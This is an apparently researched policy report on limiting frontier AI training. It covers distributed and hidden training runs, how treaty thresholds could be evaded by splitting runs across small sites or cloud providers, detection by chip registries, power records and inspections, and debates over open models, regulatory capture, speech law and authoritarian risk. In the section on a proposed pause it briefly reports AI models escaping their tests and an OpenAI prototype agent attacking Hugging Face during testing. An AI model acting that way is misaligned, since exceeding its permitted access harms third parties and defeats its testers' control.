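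Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could train a model across 23 data centres next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The sites could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days. Splitting the run would lengthen it by at most five days and raise construction costs by less than 1%. The links would be fast enough for the sites to synchronise at every step, as in conventional training. Google has already divided a Gemini 2.5 run among neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough electricity for them.

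Each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 megawatts, and satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10. Inspectors could easily find the sites, but they would also need to know which ones worked on the same run. A law that counts a run's total FLOP automatically covers runs split across sites. A limit on the speed of a single cluster has to define linked sites as one cluster, or a company could avoid the limit by building in several places.

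RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* points out that linking sites doesn't create more chips. It estimates Europe's working capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. If all of them spent 90 days on one run at DeepSeek's efficiency, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, fewer than it took to train Grok 4.

### Volunteers on the internet

Runs over the internet are much smaller. The FLOP figures in this table come from multiplying parameters by tokens by six.

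| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites with at least 8 B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
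| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 63% of a central cluster's efficiency |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Anyone with the right hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, compressed more than 146-fold. A good home broadband connection would have been fast enough.

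Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta trained its model in a conventional data centre on almost twice as many tokens, but in 2023, with older data and methods. The comparison shows that internet training can produce a decent model, but not how much computation it wastes. The 94.5% figure doesn't measure that either, because it leaves out any loss from copies drifting apart. Other attempts have gone badly. Consilience scored 24.2% on the same test, about what random guessing would score with four possible answers to each question.

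*Agora* describes a different method, used to train Pluralis-8B. The organisers divided the model into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's machine held only one. Small machines could therefore help train a model too large for any one of them. The 40-day run continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

None of these projects was secret, so a regulator could find them by reading their websites. It would then have to decide who was responsible for a model that dozens of strangers had trained. But in both *Agora* and Covenant-72B, the organisers ran a program that checked machines or their contributions, so the regulator could start with the organisers.

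The Covenant-72B run was about a thousandth the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that internet runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, four times as fast as the largest conventional runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years at those rates. It doubts that the organisers can find enough chips to catch up before 2030. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's spare machines and at its peak speed could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's, with some $30 billion of equipment, could perform about 3 × 10^27. A run on the scale of Folding@home would be much smaller than Grok 4's, but it would still use twenty times as many operations as a ceiling of 10^24 allows.

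### How many sites would a hidden run need?

Suppose a developer uses only groups of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave unmonitored, and wants to finish in 90 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak speed, so in 90 days it could perform

10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP

DeepSeek got only about a third of that speed, which triples the number of chips needed. The table's last column also includes Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from splitting a run, which grows with the number of sites.

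| Size of run | At peak speed | At DeepSeek's efficiency | With the loss from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 13 chips, 1 site | 39 chips, 3 sites | About 50 chips, 3 sites |
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 chips, 8 sites | 390 chips, 24 sites | 850 chips, 53 sites |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 chips, 800 sites | 39,000 chips, 2,400 sites | 260,000 chips, 16,000 sites |

The loss may be smaller than this. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, simulated split runs and found that dividing the work usually adds little computation, unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. Nobody has tried splitting a run across thousands of sites, so the last two columns are best read as a range.

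The 16-chip limit is a serious obstacle to a run of 10^26 FLOP. At about $500,000 per site, the chips for that run would cost between $1.2 billion and $8 billion, compared with $12 million to $26 million for a run at the treaty's ceiling. A patient developer could use fewer sites, with six to nine for a one-year run or three or four for a two-year run. Parshall estimates that about two years is the longest secret run worth starting, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one.

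The treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model is even weaker, since three sites could reach it in 90 days. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread out than pre-training, because machines can generate the answers used for training with little communication. In a run called INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped train a model this way.

MIRI has acknowledged a gap in its draft treaty. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a developer could secretly link thousands of small groups of chips despite the ban and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was part of anything larger. The draft treaty counted chips as one cluster if the links between them were faster than 25 gigabits per second, but training Covenant-72B needed only a fiftieth of that speed.

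MIRI responded by adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. With DiLoCo, each site needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an unregistered site could have only nine of them instead of 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. The method in *Agora* does not need a whole copy at each site, but it is less efficient. MIRI says its simulator includes networks that divide a model this way. Governments could lower the limits further, but then more universities and small companies would have to register their machines.

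### Tracking the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Small sites can work together as one large one, but nearly all advanced chips pass through a few factories, where officials could count them. Owners would have to report how many chips they have and where they keep them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work for new chips even under a low ceiling.

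The chips already in circulation are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, but that is still several times the number needed for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Even a registry that covered 99.9% of all chips would miss about 20,000, enough for more than twenty hidden runs at the treaty's ceiling. A registry of specialised chips would also omit consumer graphics cards, which were used for most of the Pluralis-8B training run. That run passed the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty requires approval.

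A developer might rent chips instead of buying them. Cloud companies would need little new technology to report large customers, but those customers would lose some confidentiality. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could divide a run among several providers and stay below each one's reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. Regulators could counter this by adding up each customer's use across all providers. Only two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make providers check who their customers are.

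Satellite searches require nobody's permission, but they can't find small sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has cooling towers or chillers far too large for an ordinary building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

### Following the electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity records can reveal small sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. Parshall is more optimistic. A group of 16 H100s with its cooling draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, which practically rules out hiding it in a house. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most of them use much less at night, while a training site runs around the clock. Among 796 larger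 buildings with detailed records, only six used power that steadily. If that share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 suspicious buildings to check.

Utilities already do similar work. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared the power leaving its substations with the total on customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as 16 chips. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%. This method only detects theft, so it would not expose a developer who paid for its electricity.

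Electricity records also would not expose a small site inside a much larger user of power. Inspectors would have to visit buildings, and the number of visits depends on the size of the hidden network. If they visit a random fraction *f* of the possible buildings, their chance of missing all *n* sites is

(1 − f)^n

Inspectors would need only about 1,200 visits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 2,400 sites among the 943,000 buildings. If there were 53 sites, they would need about 52,000 visits, and if there were four, they would have to visit half the buildings. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, and Parshall finds that many of the scenarios in the study would take a similar number. These figures assume that inspectors recognise a training site when they see one and that the developer doesn't generate its own power.

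The records can also show when a business is open and how hard its machines are working, so this method intrudes on many people who have nothing to do with AI. It also needs the local utility's cooperation, which foreign inspectors won't get if the government is hiding its own training run.

### Checking a known site

Once inspectors know about a site, they have to find out what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the owner logs every job and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. The log must be almost complete, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s that left 5% of its time unexplained could have performed 1.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, more than the treaty's ceiling.

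Inspectors could test the log by repeating a sample of the jobs and comparing the results. Since this exposes the owner's code and data, they would need a secure data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. A less intrusive option is to restrict a group's outside connections so that it can send answers to users but not gradients to other sites. DiLoCo makes this option less effective too, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests whether the limits would work against a method of that kind.

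Devices on or next to the chips could do some of the inspectors' work. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so the device would have to resist tampering. Another design puts a secure processor next to each chip to record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years, but in 2026 such devices were still at the prototype and demonstration stage.

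Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, without new technology, to count the chips, install cameras and question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding a forbidden run from such inspectors to taking off from an airport unseen by air-traffic control. The comparison fits known data centres, but not sites that inspectors have never heard of. For those, MIRI's treaty includes challenge inspections, in which the United States or China could demand to see a suspicious site. Governments would find these inspections hardest to accept at military sites.

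Whistleblowers could also reveal unknown sites. MIRI expects a secret frontier-scale run to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks some of the technicians would surely talk. The argument is convincing for a network of that size, but a few loyal technicians could look after 53 sites.

| Method | What people must reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and where they are | Partial records exist |
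| Cloud reporting | Customers' identities and chip use | Providers already have the data |
| Satellite images | Whatever is visible from above | In use for large sites |
| Electricity records | Businesses' power use through the day | In use against theft and drug growers, but not known to be in use against AI sites |
| Devices on chips | Location, and perhaps activity | Prototypes |
| On-site and challenge inspections | Access to buildings and staff | Possible now, with political agreement |
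| Repeating jobs | Code and data | Research |
| Whistleblowing | What staff know about their employer | Common in other fields |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends combining measures, including forensic accounting to detect unexplained spending on hardware, chip tracking and whistleblowing.

### Could governments leave it too late?

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. Chips may spread to too many owners, distributed training may improve, and better methods may let small clusters train dangerous models. Limits on training would then come too late, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

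Barnett thinks that better methods and the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, and that nobody would know in advance which step would go too far. He recommends acting early with measures that are much less burdensome than a halt: locating existing chips, putting location devices on new ones, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. He would also limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres. That would make things harder for a university that wants its own machines, whether or not a government ever imposed a ceiling.

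MIRI says inspectors would almost certainly discover a secret network large enough for frontier training. The calculations support this for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would require billions of dollars of chips and thousands of sites. Epoch AI adds that leading companies have little reason to train over the internet, because they can afford their own efficient data centres. Even Covenant-72B depended on chips that only a few factories can make, so Mueller, a critic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, goes too far for now when he says that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling every kind of networked computer.

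How long MIRI's answer holds depends on how quickly training methods improve. At the sixfold yearly rate, a developer could match today's run of 10^26 FLOP with only 10^24 after 2.6 years. A hidden network could then complete the run in 90 days with 24 to 53 sites instead of at least 2,400. A network that small could escape most of the searches that would expose the larger one. A registry started then would also have to find every untracked chip sold in the meantime.

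## Do the rules reach too many people and too much activity?

To find a small hidden training run, inspectors would have to search the kinds of machines that universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses own. Many people, whatever they think of existential risk, oppose limits on training because they expect the rules to spread from a few companies to everyone else, end the open release of models, shield the largest companies from competition, and restrict research and speech.

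### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. The safety training is also cheap to remove. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. If the law holds the original developer responsible for modified copies, the developer's lawyers may advise it never to publish a model.

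Whether the rules reached too far was one of the main disputes over SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that no developer could predict every use of its model, and that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that someone might later have to delete. The final text dealt with the worry about deletion by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. It only partly dealt with the worry about unpredictable uses, because it still required developers to take reasonable care that cheaply modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

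Supporters replied that reasonable care doesn't require a guarantee that no harm will occur. A developer could test what people could do with a modified copy, and could leave detailed material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data. That is a good answer for a model that passes the tests. But suppose the tests showed that $200 of retraining would turn a model into a useful guide to making a pandemic virus. Publishing its parameters could hardly count as reasonable care, while a company that kept them private could still sell access and block dangerous requests. The bill would then have stopped an open release, as its supporters would have wanted, so better drafting can't remove the conflict between the bill's aim and open release.

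Open models have substantial benefits. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), cites research finding that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. The firm invests in AI start-ups, and the saving is hypothetical, but cheaper models help businesses that can't afford the leading ones. Researchers can also examine open models in ways that closed ones don't allow.

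AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for openness by default even for the most capable models, while acknowledging that their risks are less well understood than those of older ones. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, warns that open models will eventually pose the same dangers as today's frontier models unless someone intervenes. Waiting for a period after a model's first use before releasing its parameters would partly address both concerns. Developers would have time to discover what the model can do before a release they can't reverse, but open models would always trail closed ones.

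The laws in force restrict open models less than SB 1047 would have. California's SB 53 does not hold developers responsible for other people's modifications, and its security requirement covers only unreleased parameters. Even SB 1047 would have had no immediate effect on open models, because the largest one at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about a third of the computation needed to fall under the bill. A stricter national law would also have a limited effect on the danger, because Americans could still download DeepSeek's models if American companies stopped publishing theirs.

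### Start-ups and fixed costs

A safety report takes about as much work at a company with 20 employees as at one with 5,000. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) argues that the privacy laws of more than 20 American states burden small firms most for this reason, since they have less business to spread the cost over. Europe's general privacy law provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after it took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

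The best-known estimate of compliance costs for AI covers products, not training runs. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000. The higher figure is 17% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €2 million a year, and 0.07% for one that takes in €500 million.

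The main reply is that thresholds limit the rules to a few large developers. Europe's privacy law covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, whereas Epoch AI could identify only 12 developers above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and a start-up that builds its product on another company's model has nothing to file under it. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* fiercely opposes a pause but accepts "guardrails for the largest frontier models".

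Licensing is a harder case, because a newcomer may be able to afford the paperwork but not the wait. Suppose a start-up has rented 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used, at $2 per chip-hour, and has to hold on to them for 90 days while officials consider its application:

2,048 × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ $8.8 million

That is more than the whole DeepSeek-V3 run cost. An established company could use its idle chips to serve customers in the meantime. The Daily Wire compares a pause to India's "License Raj", a permit system in which large firms hired lawyers and cultivated officials while small firms did not grow. A short legal deadline for each decision would remove much of this disadvantage, though a rushed regulator might approve a run it didn't understand.

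The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would reach far smaller developers. It requires approval and inspection for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $17,000. If the process took $50,000 of staff time, it would quadruple the cost of the smallest covered runs but add only 3% to the cost of a run at the treaty's ceiling.

A cap affects competition differently from a licence. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. A limit that applies only to the leaders should, by itself, help the others catch up. California's SB 27 would work that way, because it covers only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The critics' fear is more plausible if followers have to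 stop too, or if the cap leads the largest companies to move computing power from research to serving customers more cheaply. Cheaper service would help start-ups that buy access to models, but those that sell their own would face tougher competition.

### Who writes the rules

Large companies may also shape regulation to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has long studied the public writings of technology executives, makes this charge against Amodei's first essay on pacing. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

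Karpf's best example is the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and an evaluator on the same salary would depend on money from Anthropic's backers. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

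The danger is real, but a company's interest in a rule doesn't prove that the rule is bad. Mandatory evaluators would be a small burden for Anthropic, since it has already agreed to have them. A waiting period before using a new model for research would be a larger one, because the company with the best model has the most to lose by leaving it idle. In his second essay, published after Karpf's article, Amodei answers part of the criticism by proposing that government agencies have the power to block a release. He does not settle how evaluators should be paid. New York already charges large developers for part of their regulator's costs, and a similar fee could pay for evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor employ.

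Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that several leading executives supported a coordinated slowdown, while others bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Companies that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an exemption from that law a ruse. Yet a pause has to be collective to work, as Lawfare points out. A limit written into law would avoid most of this problem, because each company would obey the government rather than negotiate with its competitors.

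Critics who fear capture disagree about the remedy. Karpf wants stronger public enforcement. Chilson (2025) testified to the House of Representatives that policymakers should protect competition by removing old barriers and not creating new ones. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that waiting too long would also entrench the large companies. The Civitas Institute adds that capture is easier in a market with few firms, so a government that waits for the market to concentrate may find it harder to write independent rules.

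### What would a pause stop?

In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause AI development. He cited the incidents in which models had escaped their tests, and new viruses that a Stanford team had created with the help of AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a detailed reply by Juan Londoño.

Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, blames the incidents at Anthropic and Meta on testers who had left the models connected to the internet by mistake. He takes the attack on Hugging Face more seriously, but thinks the response should be better test environments. He argues that a pause would let attackers catch up, because they can make up for a weaker model with more human labour, while defenders need the best models to stay ahead. He also points out that the Stanford viruses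 attack bacteria, including some that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, so they could lead to treatments for drug-resistant infections. Huddleston (2026) made Cato's case more generally in September in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, arguing that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation.

Londoño says that a pause would stop AI from improving farming and public services. That is overstated if the pause covers only new training runs, because people could keep using existing models and find new uses for them, though they would miss the improvements that better models would have brought. The argument that a pause would hold back defenders is strongest against a pause in one country. A worldwide limit would also hold back attackers' future models, but it would not stop criminals from modifying existing open models.

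The loss to medicine is harder to dismiss. Some of the researchers behind the Stanford viruses also helped build Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is twice the treaty's ceiling, so a similar model would need one of the exceptions the treaty allows for medical technology. An automatic exception would be risky, because the skills that help a model design a virus that infects bacteria might also help it design one that infects people.

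Cato doesn't oppose every rule. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño called a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading AI companies in many ways a positive step. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after the midterm elections, he urged Congress to pass light-touch regulation. He objects to stopping development, and that objection has little force against a law that makes companies isolate their tests.

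### Research and the First Amendment

Limits on training are easier to defend than limits on what researchers may study or publish. The U.S. First Amendment protects scientific publication. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is the best-known case on whether it also protects software.

In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department classed the program as a weapon, so he needed an export licence. He sued, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled in his favour. They held that scientists can use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges found them unlawful because they gave officials almost unlimited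 discretion and lacked firm deadlines and proper court review.

The ruling is weaker than its fame suggests. The judges called their decision narrow and did not hold that all software is speech. The full appeal court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeal court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But a government can sometimes restrict code even if it is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code is protected but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at the ideas in it.

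A paper that explains a training method has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection, followed by training code that researchers share and read. A model's parameters have a weaker claim, because no person wrote them and nobody can read them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects what AI models write, partly because users have a right to receive information. A developer could use that argument to say that a ban on sharing parameters takes away a means of speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

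Running a computation on thousands of chips looks more like industrial activity than speech, so a limit on the size of training runs would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, partly because a generous exemption meant that only 14 of the state's 388 newspapers had to pay it. If a court decided that training a model was like publishing, a high threshold that spared small developers could likewise look like singling out a few large speakers. The state would answer that it chose those companies because their models might be dangerous, not because of the content of the models' output.

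Reporting rules can raise a speech problem too, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with content such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. California could reply that a company's account of its own safety tests is closer to the factual information that sellers must already give about their products.

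The treaty's ban on research faces the greatest legal difficulty. Scher and colleagues want the ban to have almost no effect outside AI, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. The history of the transformer shows why a narrow ban is hard to write. The 2017 paper that introduced it was about machine translation, and its larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the level at which the treaty requires approval. To keep the transformer from improving general AI, a ban would have had to forbid that translation paper.

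Scher and colleagues cite American restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed similar information. Hydrogen bomb designs also have few peaceful uses, whereas a better way to train models could improve software in every industry. Outside the United States, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be free of constraint, although governments can limit that freedom for strong enough reasons.

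### From a few companies to everyone

A cap meant to hold capabilities steady has to fall as training methods improve, and so does the treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s. The table shows how far that limit would have to fall, with chip prices held at their 2025 level.

| Time from the start | Limit if methods improve threefold a year | Limit if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 H100s, $500,000 | 16 H100s, $500,000 |
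| 1 year | 5.3 H100s, $170,000 | 2.7 H100s, $83,000 |
| 2 years | 1.8 H100s, $56,000 | 0.4 of an H100, $14,000 |
| 3 years | 0.6 of an H100, $19,000 | 0.07 of an H100, $2,300 |

Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 in 2024 and the University of Texas at Austin one of 600, so large research universities would be over the limit from the first day. So would any bank, drug company or hospital group that had spent half a million dollars on AI hardware. After two years at the slower rate, the limit would cover equipment that a single research group or small engineering firm might own. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, is roughly a sixth as fast as an H100. The limit would cover one after about four years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one.

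Scher and colleagues write that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead.

Lawmakers can keep reporting and testing laws from spreading in this way by raising the threshold once models of a given size have proved harmless, but they may neglect to do so. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. Congress never adjusted the figure for inflation, and banks now file about 20 million reports a year. The reach of a fixed compute threshold would grow even faster, because training runs have grown much faster than prices.

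California and New York both narrowed their AI laws before they took effect, but the draft federal bill that David Sacks criticised would widen the scope by lowering the threshold.

### Which safeguards answer which objections?

Lawmakers can meet some of these objections by changing the particular draft they apply to, but no safeguard will satisfy a critic who objects to the aim of the rule.

| Objection | Safeguard | What the safeguard leaves unsolved |
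|---|---|---|
| Developers can't control modified copies of open models | End the developer's responsibility when someone else makes a major change | Some models become dangerous after minor changes |
| Fixed costs favour large companies | Revenue tests, high thresholds, deadlines for licences | Small developers may train dangerous models later |
| Companies capture their regulator | Evaluators whom the government chooses and a levy pays for | Companies can still offer them much better salaries |
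| Licences restrict speech | Clear criteria, short deadlines, prompt court review | A ban on publishing methods is still a ban |
| Scope grows over time | Thresholds that rise, laws that expire | A cap has to fall to hold capabilities steady |

Court review of licensing decisions would have addressed much of what troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. A company that was refused a licence for a training run could make the regulator defend its decision in court. But the judge would have to weigh a danger that experts can't measure, and might defer to the regulator. If judges demanded firm proof instead, the regulator could rarely refuse a licence.

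Expiry dates force lawmakers to look at a rule again. The treaty sets one for emergency changes to its thresholds. Legislators often, but not always, renew expiring laws with little debate. Congress extended a surveillance power from the Patriot Act of 2001 several times before letting it lapse in 2020. If a cap expired, it could cause the sudden jump in capabilities that Larsen and colleagues warn of, though lawmakers could reduce that risk by relaxing the cap in steps.

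Exemptions protect particular groups but also give others a reason to resemble them. New York's exemption for academic research reduces safety little as long as universities can't afford frontier runs. The EU's broader exemption might have covered the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. An exemption for small academic projects would protect most researchers without exempting the largest companies.

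## Would enforcing the limits create dangers of its own?

To stop every dangerous training run, governments would need to control the world's AI chips, monitor their use, and have a way to deal with countries that refuse to take part. Some critics think such powers could themselves cause a catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because it would end humanity's chance of a better future. Anyone who argues for limits because of existential risk therefore has to count this danger too.

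Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, weighs these dangers against those of having no limits. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, wants governments to gain the ability to slow AI development. He complains that opponents of a slowdown who accept that AI could be catastrophic seem to have no plan for the case where only a slowdown would save humanity. But he thinks some limits could do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power or giving authoritarian states an advantage.

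### Who would control the chips?

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a specialist who advised the US government on chip export controls, argues that strict control of computing power could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. Whoever ran the system would have enormous power, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on the chips. According to the essay, this is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening, and the result could be worse than extinction if it involved vast suffering.

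Supporters of strict control often point out that governments already control uranium. The essay argues that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can follow it to a power station without learning anything about the people who use the electricity. AI chips can do almost any kind of computing, so an inspector can only tell a forbidden job from a permitted one by looking at the job itself. The writer spent months looking for a technique that would identify the dangerous uses and keep the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

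The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would exempt small groups of chips, which protects most chip owners. But millions of people depend on large data centres they don't own, and an official who could shut those down would have power over every business that relied on them.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, worries more about the people who would still be allowed to build AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that a company with full access to a powerful model can retrain it, study its parameters and use it to build a better one, while the public gets only a restricted service. He argues that licences would widen that gap, and that the board issuing them could become the most powerful group in the world. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) likewise argues that fear of superintelligence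 is making AI less transparent and more consolidated.

Howard's objection is stronger against licensing than against a ban. Licensing lets a few companies build models that nobody else may build, whereas a low ceiling bans everyone from building them. But enforcing the ceiling requires the control over chips that *Draconian measures* warns about. Howard would regulate only how people use AI, arguing that a model can't do harm until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face makes this argument less convincing, because the damage happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents.

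Carlsmith is not very worried about national regulators. The US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could approve models without controlling them. International approval is harder because there is no neutral body to give it. A Chinese official who checked the safety of an American model would see the methods behind it, and the US would expect those methods to reach secret Chinese projects. The two countries could avoid this by sharing everything and building AI together, but then a single project would control the world's most powerful AI. Carlsmith is most worried by plans in which one country or alliance uses AI to gain overwhelming military power, then uses that power to impose limits on everyone else.

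Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule. The American and Chinese vetoes would stop either government from running the treaty alone, though the two could still act together against other countries.

The trade-off resembles the earlier break-even condition. If a treaty cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, and permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction, then making tyranny five percentage points more likely would cancel the treaty's whole benefit. There are hardly any estimates to put into this calculation. The economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for another thousand. His guess has all the weaknesses of the extinction estimates.

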